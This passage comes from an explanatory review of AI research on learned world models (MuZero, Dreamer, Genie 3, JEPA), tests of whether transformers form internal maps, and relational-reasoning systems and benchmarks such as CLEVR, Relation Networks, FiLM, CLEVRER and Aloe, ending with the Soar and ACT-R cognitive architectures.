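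Weber and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent solved 85% of levels. A standard network without a simulator solved fewer than 60%, and an enlarged one solved 70%. They then swapped in a much worse simulator, which duplicated or lost objects after a few steps. The agent did about as well as before, apparently because it had learned to use the first simulated steps and ignore the rest. A simpler agent, which added up the simulated rewards and treated them as accurate, failed badly with the poor simulator.

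DeepMind's Generative Query Network, which Eslami and colleagues published in 2018, simulated only changes of viewpoint. One network combined a few images of a scene, each labelled with the camera's position, into a single vector. A second network used that vector to draw the scene from a new position. The system learned without object labels, but its scenes were static, so it was closer to a perception module than to a simulator of the effects of an agent's actions.

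### MuZero predicts only what planning needs

All of these models learned by predicting or redrawing images. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, argued that this spends most of a model's capacity on details that may not matter for the decision. Their system, MuZero, consists of three learned functions:

- s⁰ = h(recent observations) turns the screen or board into an internal state;
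- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next state;
- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) predicts which moves are promising and how well the game will go from there.

A tree search, which people designed, uses these functions to explore possible futures before each move, 800 of them in board games and 50 in Atari games. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce

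loss = Σ (error in reward + error in value + error in moves), summed over the present and five steps ahead,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The target for the moves is the search's own, better-considered choice, so the search improves the network and the improved network then guides the next search. No term in the loss compares the internal state with the real screen or board. MuZero could represent a chess position in any form, as long as it led to the right predictions.

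MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although only AlphaZero had been given the rules for simulating moves ahead. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which had no world model. Planning mattered less in Atari than in Go. MuZero played Atari well even when it simulated only one step per move, which suggests that training had already given the network most of the benefit of the search.

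MuZero was still hand-assembled, because people chose its three functions and wrote its search. But joint training tied its simulator to the goal it was trained on. Training MuZero to score highly at Frostbite doesn't require it to represent things that matter only for a different goal, such as touching every ice floe once. It therefore lacks some of the flexibility that Lake and colleagues wanted.

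### Dreamer moves into one transformer

The Dreamer series of agents, led by Danijar Hafner, kept the goal of predicting everything the agent observes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3, which has a world model, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. All three train at the same time while the agent plays, and the actor and critic learn from 16-step sequences simulated by the world model.

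With a single group of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari games. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged curriculum, which requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items, from wood to an iron pickaxe to a diamond. Every copy that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. Two further experiments may help explain why large general networks won. Performance fell much more when the researchers stopped observation reconstruction from shaping the model's internal states than when they stopped reward prediction from doing so. When they enlarged the model from 12 million to 400 million parameters, it scored higher and needed less play to learn.

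Dreamer 4 goes much further towards a single network. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used a 400-million-parameter compressor for video frames and a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer for nearly everything else. They first trained the transformer to predict 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Then they added extra tokens to the same transformer, from which small output layers predict actions, rewards and values. Finally, they kept the transformer fixed and improved the agent's choice of actions by reinforcement learning inside the simulation. The agent did not play the real game until it was tested.

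The agent built on the world model obtained a diamond in Minecraft in 7 of 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the first agent to do so from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model pretrained on far more data. The world model was a better starting point than Gemma 3 even for plain imitation of the human players, so it had learned something useful for acting from predicting video. Most of that knowledge didn't depend on knowing what the players had pressed, since the model responded to actions nearly as accurately with keyboard and mouse records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours as with all of them.

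Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also had a person play inside the simulation, with tasks such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with five in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 is limited by a memory of only 9.6 seconds.

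Its designers did keep one internal restriction. The tokens that choose actions can draw on the tokens that simulate the game, but not the other way round. Otherwise, the simulation could depend on the agent's task as well as on its actions, and a model given the task of collecting wood might start predicting that trees will fall. They also trained the simulation on ordinary play, without the extra clips of successful play used to teach actions, because those would have made its predictions too optimistic. Both measures guard against errors like those the Doom controller exploited. People also wrote the list of subtasks that guides the agent towards the diamond.

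### Generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic world that a person or an agent can move through. It was trained on many kinds of real video and games, so it is much broader than Dreamer 4, but users can do much less in it. According to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, Genie 3 accepts camera movements and one general "interact" button, and models of its kind still have trouble simulating the precise physics of objects. Transformer reports that its worlds last only a few minutes.

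In September 2026, Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs released a rival. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single transformer, trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes, that generates up to a minute of video along a camera path chosen by the user. World Labs had complained that Genie 3 and its own earlier model show "what a viewer would see, not what is", and the new model addresses this because it can also output explicit 3D geometry. In November, World Labs released a version for real-time exploration. These systems are monolithic in design, but they remain limited as simulators for an agent, because seeing a kitchen from every angle doesn't tell a robot what will happen if it pulls out the bottom plate of a stack.

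### Do language models learn world models unasked?

The PredNet paper argued that predicting video well requires some model of what the video shows. If the same is true of text, a language model might acquire a simulator that nobody designed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello, training a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They gave the network no board or rules, and at first it had no information about which squares were neighbours.

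After training, the transformer's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still just 0.02%. They then trained probes, small networks that predict the state of the board from the transformer's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained transformer. When they altered the internal activity so that the probe read one disc as black instead of white, the transformer's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this representation to choose moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language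 models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a version of Connect Four. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues proposed a stricter test. When two different routes lead to the same place, a model that tracks its position should allow the same continuations after both.

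Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using three kinds of route: shortest paths, slightly varied shortest paths and random walks. All three models nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But on the stricter test, the shortest-path model scored 10%, the varied-path model 5% and the random-walk model 50%. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they forced detours by replacing 1% of turns with other legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were replaced.

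Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these models and partly reversed the verdict. They found that the random-walk model contains a very accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could reliably read the taxi's current position from the model's internal activity. When they edited that activity to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn from there. The model makes errors because thousands of intersections share a small part of its internal space. On long, unusual rides, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's signal can take over. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

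This doesn't hold for the other two models. The same method could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the one trained on varied shortest paths. Similarly, in Othello, the transformer trained on random games did well on the stricter test, while one trained on championship games did badly. A model trained only on sensible behaviour can predict it without learning much about the rest of the world. The championship collection was also far smaller, which could explain some of the difference in Othello. Among the taxi models, the difference can't come from architecture alone, since the random-walk model and the one trained on varied paths had the same design and size.

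A second study by Vafa's group, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict accurately even for new solar systems. The study then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to predict these forces easily, but this one's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each part of the data. A model can therefore predict motion accurately without having learned the general law that would carry over to a new task, which is what Lake and colleagues had meant by a causal model.

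These transformers were small and each was trained on one narrow domain, so the results don't settle how large language models represent the world. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, describes a method in which one language model both proposes actions and predicts their results, while a tree search compares the outcomes. With a 33-billion-parameter model, this produced better plans than GPT-4 reasoning step by step. But the survey also reports that such simulations become substantially less accurate as they get longer, the old problem of accumulating errors. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) attributes the weakness to the training objective, since language models learn to predict observations, while planning needs a model of the hidden state behind them. To test this, it compares leading language models with reinforcement-learning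 agents in a game defined only by written rules. However, the agents start from a formal model already extracted from those rules, so much of the work has been done for them.

Developers have also begun to deliberately train language models as simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one that predicts how seven kinds of software environment, including web pages, command lines and Android phones, will respond to an agent's next action. The simulator is again a separate component whose job people chose, but it is a general-purpose language model.

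### Joint-embedding prediction and AMI Labs

LeCun doesn't expect text prediction or video generation to produce a good enough world model. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed as one part of a larger agent design. A JEPA encodes what it has observed as a vector and predicts the vector of what it will observe next, or of a part of the scene that it can't see, without reconstructing the pixels. When a robot reaches for a cup, the model can keep track of the cup's position and ignore the reflections on it. This would solve Slot Attention's problem with detailed backgrounds. But the encoder could learn to give every scene the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so the training needs something extra to prevent this. MuZero prevents it by predicting rewards and values, and Dreamer by reconstructing images.

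The best-known practical result comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned from video. Meta adapted it to robots by training it further on video of robots at work, and a planner used its predictions to compare possible movements. *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* (Triggs, 2026) reports that the system completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. The tasks were short and took place in controlled laboratories. The results show that a model can support physical planning without generating images, but not that it does so better than Dreamer 4 or a language model, because nobody ran the same test on those.

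The idea can also be used with language models' existing architecture. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) applied a related objective to the Manhattan taxi rides, training an ordinary transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues recovered 94.8% of the street connections from a model of this kind, compared with 81.9% from a transformer of the same size trained only on the next turn.

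LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue JEPA at AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. Its public results so far are modest for that sum. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the JEPA training target but found current models brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's head of world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI Labs and its partners have explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but the company hasn't yet shown an agent that uses a JEPA to do what language models already do.

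## Modules for relational reasoning

A world model predicts how a scene will change. Many questions about a scene call for something else, a comparison of the things in it, and in the 2010s researchers designed modules for that job as well. The usual test was CLEVR, whose rendered scenes of simple solids also served to test perception modules. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) describe how a program generated about a million questions for 100,000 such scenes, all from 90 templates. "What colour is the cube to the left of the large metal sphere?" is a question of this kind. Every question comes with a short program, a series of steps that leads to the answer:

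1. Start with all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the large metal spheres, and check that there is exactly one.
3. Find everything to its left.
4. Keep the cubes, and check again that there is exactly one.
5. Report its colour.

The filters in steps 2 and 4 test each object separately. Step 3 is relational because being on the left depends on two objects. Other relational questions include whether two objects have the same size and how many objects share a shape.

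CLEVR is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues balanced the answers so that a network couldn't do well just by guessing from the wording. People got 92.6% of the questions right, and the best network of 2016 got 68.5%. On questions about whether two objects matched in some respect, that network got 52.3% right, when chance was 50%. They also gave a warning that applies to much of the later work: a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well on the test but would not generalise to real scenes.

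### Relation Networks

When a scene contains several objects, each described by a vector, an ordinary fully connected network takes all the vectors as one long input. It then has to learn separately how to compare the first object with the second, the first with the third, and so on for every pair of positions. It may also treat the same objects in a different order as a new input, and ten objects have about 3.6 million possible orders.

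Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind removed both problems in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. In their Relation Network, a single small network, g, compares every pair, so what it learns from one pair applies to all the others. The module adds up the outputs of g, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A second small network, f, turns the sum into an answer:

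RN(O) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

O is the set of objects, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. For CLEVR, g also receives a vector that summarises the question. If the question is how many other objects have the same shape as the green cube, g could learn to output 1 when its first object is the green cube and its second is another cube, and 0 for every other pair, so that the sum equals the answer.

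Santoro and colleagues used the cells of a convolutional grid as the Relation Network's objects instead of building a module to find objects. Four convolutional layers each halve the width and height of a 128 by 128 pixel image, leaving an 8 by 8 grid. Each of the 64 cells holds 24 numbers plus its coordinates, and the network treats it as one object even if it covers half a cube and some floor. The cells form 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs (including each cell with itself), so g runs 4,096 times for every question. Doubling the grid's width and height requires 16 times as many runs. A 16 by 16 grid has 65,536 pairs, and a 32 by 32 grid has more than a million. A perception module that delivered a list of ten objects would reduce the number of pairs to 100.

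The Relation Network scored 95.5% on CLEVR, above the human score of 92.6% and 27 points above the best network of 2016. Better training accounts for some of the gap between the networks, since the older one reached 76.6% when Santoro and colleagues tuned its settings and trained it end to end. On questions that compare two objects' attributes, the Relation Network scored 97.1% and the tuned network 75.4%. Most of the questions the Relation Network still got wrong involved objects hidden behind others or required very precise positions.

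Santoro and colleagues also trained a version on exact descriptions of the objects instead of images. It scored 96.4%, so even perfect perception would have raised the system's CLEVR score by less than one percentage point.

In a simpler test with six flat shapes per image, Santoro and colleagues compared the Relation Network with a fully connected network on top of the same convolutional layers. Both scored over 94% on questions about a single shape. On relational questions, the Relation Network stayed above 94%, while the fully connected network levelled off at 63%. They took this as strong evidence that networks without a dedicated relational component struggle to learn even very simple relations, and may be unable to learn them at all.

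### Graph networks

The Relation Network adds all its comparisons together, so it has no updated description of any single object at the end. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, which Santoro co-wrote, presents a more general module that does. It takes in a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges, and outputs a graph of the same shape with new values. The paper's running example is a set of balls joined by springs. The balls are the nodes, the springs are the edges, and gravity is a property of the whole system. One pass goes like this:

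1. For every spring, compute its force from its own properties and those of the two balls it joins: e′ = φᵉ(e, v_receiver, v_sender, u).
2. For every ball, add up the forces from its springs to get a total, ē.
3. Update every ball's position and speed: v′ = φᵛ(ē, v, u).
4. Combine all the springs and all the balls to update the properties of the whole system, such as its total energy.

Here e describes an edge, v a node and u the whole system. The functions φ are usually small trained neural networks. The module uses the same φᵉ for every spring, so one scene of four balls, each joined to the other three, supplies twelve examples of how one ball affects another. The trained module can also run on a scene with more balls. Each pass in a chain spreads a ball's influence one spring further. A Relation Network is the special case in which every pair of nodes has an edge and the module skips steps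 2 and 3.

The 2018 paper uses this design to argue for combining hand-engineering with end-to-end learning. It calls choosing between them a "false choice" and compares them to nature and nurture, which work together in biology. People choose what counts as an entity and which entities may interact, and the model learns the rest. The paper accepts that structured methods mattered most when data and computing were expensive, and that giving up some data efficiency for more flexible learning is rational when both are cheap. Its case for structure rests on combinatorial generalisation, its term for the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

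The compromise works well when somebody can supply the graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the junctions and streets of a road network. Images and text don't come with a graph, and the paper offers only a stopgap for them, treating each word or image region as a node and joining every pair. The amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of nodes, as in the Relation Network. The paper leaves better ways of finding the structure to future research.

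### A program for each question

Other researchers built in much more of the reasoning. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) objected to using one "monolithic" network for all questions, since "where is the dog?" and "how many objects are left of the toaster?" need different kinds of processing. Their system assembles a new network for every question from a kit of small ones. A standard grammar parser first reduces the question to a formula, and fixed rules turn the formula into a layout. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the layout works as follows:

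1. One *attend* module marks the red regions of the image, and another marks the circles.
2. A *re-attend* module for "above" shifts the marks on the circles upwards.
3. A *combine* module keeps the regions that both sets of marks cover.
4. A *measure* module answers yes if anything is left.

The modules pass each other heat maps, grids of numbers that are high in the marked regions. All the modules learn jointly from the final answers. The module for "red" is the one that the system inserts whenever that word appears. Nobody programs it to find red things, and training doesn't guarantee that it will.

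Andreas and colleagues tested the design on SHAPES, a set of yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes. The design scored 90.6%, compared with 65.3% for a network that combined image and question in one step and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. It also generalised to longer questions, correctly answering 89.7% of those that needed six modules after training without any such questions.

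The module network did much worse on questions that people had written about real photographs. Alone, it scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Andreas and colleagues therefore combined it with a network that processed the whole question, and the pair reached 54.8%, one point more than a plain network given both the question and the image. Much of the trouble came from the parser, which reduced a question about whether some people were most likely experiencing a work day to "be(people, likely)". The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) also traces the method's limitations to the parser. When Johnson and colleagues tried a version of the system on CLEVR, its parsing rules failed on the longer questions.

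Later module networks learned to generate the layout themselves, but they needed CLEVR's programs as training examples. One scored 96.9% when trained on all 700,000 programs and 88.6% when trained on 9,000.

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) went furthest towards explicit reasoning. NS-VQA, the system they present in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, is a neuro-symbolic system, which means that it joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. It has three parts:

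- A scene parser, made of two vision networks, turns the image into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position.
- A question parser, another neural network, translates the question into a program.
- An executor, a collection of ordinary Python functions, runs the program on the table.

The executor is hand-written rather than learned, with one function for each step that a CLEVR program can contain, such as keeping the blue objects or counting a list. Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser on 4,000 images with every object labelled. They trained the question parser on 270 sample programs, then let it improve by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the executor reached the right answer. NS-VQA scored 99.8% on CLEVR. Its table for an image takes less than 100 bytes, while earlier systems stored at least 20,000 bytes per image. People can also read the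 table and the program to see which step went wrong.

This was useful when the system failed on a variant of CLEVR that tests new combinations of shape and colour. In the training scenes, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test scenes, the two shapes swap colours. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, still describes this variant as a test of systematic generalisation. NS-VQA's score dropped from 99.8% to 63.9%, which was worse than several networks with less explicit structure. Yi and colleagues found the fault in the scene parser, which had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. They retrained only its shape recogniser, on grey images, and the score on the swapped colours rose to 98.4% without any change to the question parser or the executor.

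This repair is good evidence that modules have a practical advantage, since engineers could locate the error and fix it without changing the rest of the system. The original failure shows that explicit reasoning alone does not make a system handle new combinations, because a learned module can pick up a shortcut and pass a wrong list to rules that work correctly.

### FiLM, a network with no relational module

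Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) showed in *FiLM* that CLEVR did not require any of this machinery. Their system is a convolutional network with one addition, which lets the question adjust how the network processes the image. A convolutional network produces feature maps, grids that each record where in the image one feature appears. A second network reads the question and computes two numbers for every map, a scale γ and a shift β. The FiLM layer then replaces each map F with

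γF + β

If one map responds to cyan things, a question about cyan things can strengthen it with a large γ, and a question about something else can switch it off with a γ of zero. The main version has four such layers with 128 maps each, so the question affects the image network through just 1,024 numbers. The network has no list of objects, no program and no component that compares pairs. The computation needed for each layer of adjustment doesn't grow with the square of the number of image cells, as the Relation Network's does.

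| System | Extra labels used in training | CLEVR overall | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.6% | 86.7% |
| Best network of 2016 | None | 68.5% | 52.2% |
| Relation Network | None | 95.5% | 90.1% |
| Module network that learns layouts | 700,000 programs | 96.9% | 92.7% |
| FiLM | None | 97.7% | 94.3% |
| NS-VQA | 270 programs, 4,000 labelled scenes | 99.8% | 99.7% |

FiLM, which appeared in the same year as the Relation Network, made about half as many errors. This result counts against the claim that a network without a relational component may be unable to learn relations. *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017), an earlier paper on a closely related design, states the thesis in its title.

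An experiment by Perez and colleagues also casts doubt on CLEVR as a test of relational reasoning. In the part of their network that is adjusted by the question, they removed every operation before the final pooling step that could carry information between locations in the image. The network still scored 95.3%, nearly the same as the Relation Network. Its input features came from a large vision network trained on ordinary photographs, and they evidently contained enough about each location's surroundings to answer most of the questions without a dedicated relational module.

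People also wrote their own questions about CLEVR scenes, after being told to ask things a smart robot would find hard. Some asked about reflections, hidden objects or the colour of grass, using words that never appear in the templates. After further training on 18,000 of these questions, FiLM got 75.9% right, compared with 66.6% for the module network that learns layouts and 67.8% for the best version of NS-VQA. A question about a reflection can't be translated accurately into steps such as "keep the cubes" and "find everything to the left", so a system with a fixed set of steps has to approximate it. Johnson and colleagues had predicted this failure, and it appeared even though the images still came from CLEVR.

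NS-VQA could handle a new domain only after more design work. For scenes from Minecraft, Yi and colleagues changed the fields in the object table and wrote new kinds of questions, with categories such as "animal" and "creature". The system then scored 87.3% with 500 sample programs.

Like NS-VQA, FiLM did worse when the colours were swapped. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 75.6% because it had learned, among other things, that cubes are never cyan. Perez and colleagues partly fixed this by doing arithmetic on FiLM's scales and shifts. To count cyan cubes, they took the scales and shifts for counting cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. This method applied to a third of the questions and raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7%. The network had therefore separated colour from shape to some extent, but did not always use that separation.

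### Causes and counterfactuals in CLEVRER

CLEVR used only still images, so it did not test whether general networks could reason about events. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), some of whom had also built NS-VQA, used a physics simulator to build a harder test. *CLEVRER* contains 20,000 five-second videos of solids that slide and collide on a table, with more than 300,000 questions of four types. Descriptive questions ask what happened, and explanatory questions ask which object or event was responsible for an outcome. Predictive questions ask what will happen after the video ends. Counterfactual questions ask, for example, which collisions would still have happened without the grey cube.

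The networks Yi and colleagues tried first did well on descriptive questions but badly on all the others. Their own system, NS-DR, adds a fourth part to NS-VQA, a graph network that predicts how objects move. To answer what would happen without the grey cube, NS-DR lists the objects in each frame, translates the question into a program, simulates the scene without the cube, and runs the program on the simulated collisions. This design is close to the general agent Lake and colleagues had sketched, with perception, an intuitive physics engine and reasoning as separate parts that share a list of objects.

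A year later, DeepMind researchers entered a transformer-based network called Aloe, which Ding, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2020) describe in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*. Aloe first uses MONet, the object-finding network that preceded Slot Attention, to turn each frame into a set of object vectors. The transformer then receives the objects from all the frames, together with the words of the question, as one sequence. It learns at the same time to answer the question and to fill in object vectors that the researchers have hidden, which requires some knowledge of how objects move.

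The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. Descriptive questions have a one-word answer. For all other questions, a system must judge every option correctly to get credit.

| Question type | Best end-to-end network of 2019 | NS-DR | Aloe | Aloe without object vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 86.4% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 74.9% |
| Explanatory | 22.3% | 79.6% | 96.0% | 66.1% |
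| Predictive | 42.9% | 68.7% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| Counterfactual | 25.1% | 42.2% | 75.6% | 32.4% |

In 2019 the assembled system, NS-DR, had won easily on questions about causes and predictions. Aloe beat it on all four question types, by the widest margin on counterfactuals, where NS-DR's built-in simulator should have helped most. The simulator was NS-DR's weakness there. Yi and colleagues noted that their system did worse when it had to predict motion far ahead, and correct logic can't fix an answer based on the wrong collisions. DCL, an improved neuro-symbolic system that other researchers published at about the same time as Aloe, reached only 46.5% on counterfactuals.

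Aloe also needed less help from people. NS-DR learned from videos with labelled objects and from 1,000 sample programs, while Aloe used only the videos, the questions and the correct answers. But Aloe needed a lot of data, and with half of the labelled data it scored 37% on counterfactual questions, below NS-DR's score with all of it.

The last column shows how much Aloe relied on its object encoder. Ding and colleagues replaced the object vectors with a grid of features from an ordinary convolutional network, much like the cells in the Relation Network. Although they had already trained that network on similar scenes from CLEVR, accuracy dropped by 19 to 43 percentage points and fell below NS-DR's on every type of question. On CLEVRER, then, a learned reasoner beat a programmed one, but this doesn't show that a general network could do without a separate stage for finding objects. MONet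 learned to find objects without labels, but people still decided to give the transformer objects as input.

Four years later, some designs still had this division. *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024) tested a new network on CLEVRER videos with questions written by people. The network used a pretrained object detector from the original CLEVRER work, but none of the programs.

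Aloe could also move between tasks. To apply NS-DR to CATER, a test of tracking an object while others cover it, engineers would have to replace its rules about collisions with rules about hiding and change the perception module to match. Aloe ran on CATER with the same design and roughly equalled the best specialised trackers. It then ran on ACRE, a test in which a machine lights up if certain objects are on it and the system has to work out which ones. Using the settings from CATER, Aloe scored 93.9% on the harder version at the first attempt, compared with 67.4% for a neuro-symbolic system built for the task. The neuro-symbolic system did better on questions whose answers have to be pieced together from several indirect clues, getting 88.4% right compared with Aloe's 71.2%.

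### Self-attention compares all pairs

The transformer inside Aloe has no part called a relational module, but each of its layers does much the same work as one. The mechanism is self-attention. It takes in a set of vectors x₁ to xₙ, which may stand for words, image patches or objects, and computes a new vector for each:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(Qxᵢ · Kxₘ / √d)

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the number of entries in each of the vectors Qx and Kx. The dot product Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ measures how relevant element j is to element i. As in Slot Attention, the exponentials and the division turn these scores into shares. Each new vector is an average of information from all the elements, weighted by those shares.

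In the sentence "The ball hit the cube because it was rolling", the scores for the word "it" might be 2 for "ball", 1 for "cube" and 0 for "it" itself after the division by √d. If we ignore the other words, the shares are e² / (e² + e + 1), or 67%, for "ball", 24% for "cube" and 9% for "it". The new vector for "it" contains mostly information about the ball, which the next layer can use to determine what was rolling.

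Like the Relation Network, self-attention applies one learned comparison to every pair and sums the results. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, co-written by Ashish Vaswani, who also co-wrote the transformer paper, describes self-attention as a graph network with an edge between every pair of nodes. Transformer layers run several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the paper interprets these as different types of edge.

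Self-attention differs from the Relation Network in two important ways. The Relation Network's g is a multilayer network that outputs a vector for each pair of elements, while self-attention reduces each pair to one number, which takes much less computation. The Relation Network then adds the vectors for all pairs into a single total, while self-attention returns one vector per element. Because this output has the same form as the input, engineers can stack dozens of self-attention layers. If the task is to find the cube to the left of the cylinder that is behind the sphere, one layer can relate the cylinder to the sphere and a later one can relate the cube to that cylinder.

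Self-attention also inherited the heavy computation of pairwise comparison. The 196 image patches in a Vision Transformer form 38,416 ordered pairs. A language model normally compares each token only with itself and earlier tokens, but a text of 1,000 tokens still produces about 500,000 pairs. Each layer makes these comparisons several times in parallel, once per attention head.

To measure what this mechanism contributed, Ding and colleagues replaced Aloe's transformer with a fully connected network that had 20 million parameters instead of 15 million. Accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 75.6% to 9.9%, about the level of random guessing. Another version, which let objects interact directly only within a frame and then compared whole frames with each other, scored 55.1%. So Santoro and colleagues had been right that a plain fully connected network handles relations badly, and that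 comparing all pairs helps a great deal. But the field dropped the idea of a separate module for these comparisons. A transformer uses the same comparison mechanism for grammar, arithmetic and the positions of cubes, and training determines what each layer compares.

A network that can compare everything with everything won't necessarily learn the right comparisons. The transformers that learned Manhattan taxi routes had self-attention in every layer, but two of the three still failed to form a usable map. Aloe's successes came on synthetic scenes, after training on thousands of examples of the same kind. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that hidden biases in such tests might let a network score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

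## Joining the modules into one agent

NS-DR joined perception, simulation and reasoning, but it could only answer questions about videos. An agent also has to choose actions, carry them out in time, and remember things it can no longer see. Researchers have assembled such agents since the 1980s, first from hand-written rules and later from neural networks.

### One decision in Soar

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s. As Laird explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar uses the same memories and processes for every task. Agents differ in the knowledge people give them, most of it written as if-then rules. The modules exchange information through a shared working memory, which holds the current situation as short statements such as "B is on the table".

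Soar's manual uses a toy task with three blocks, A, B and C, which start side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. With a robot arm to move the blocks, the first decision would go like this:

1. Input: perception adds statements to working memory that A, B and C are blocks and that each is on the table.
2. Elaboration: all rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. One rule adds that every block is clear, since nothing is on top of it. Others propose moves. Any of the three blocks can go on either of the other two, so there are six proposals. Further rules rate the proposals, for example by marking one as better than another.
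3. Selection: a fixed procedure compares the ratings and selects one move, say B onto C.
4. Application: the rules for that move put a command for the arm into working memory.
5. Output: the command goes to the arm, and the cycle starts again.

The manual's own program rates all six moves as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. Without any ratings, Soar would reach an impasse and open a substate, in which it runs the same cycle on the problem of which move to choose. There it could simulate each move, find that putting B on C leads to the finished tower in two moves, and rate that move as best. Soar can therefore plan without a planning module. It then traces which facts this reasoning depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule, a process called chunking. The next time those facts hold, the new rule rates the move immediately.

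ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar cycle but a much narrower working memory, made up of a fixed set of buffers. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists these as goal, retrieval, perceptual and motor buffers. Each holds one small packet of facts. If the goal buffer contains the problem 7 + 8, one rule matches it and requests the sum from long-term memory. The memory module puts "7 + 8 = 15" into the retrieval buffer, and on a later cycle another rule uses it to write down the answer. Only one rule fires per cycle, whereas Soar fires every matching rule and then selects one action.

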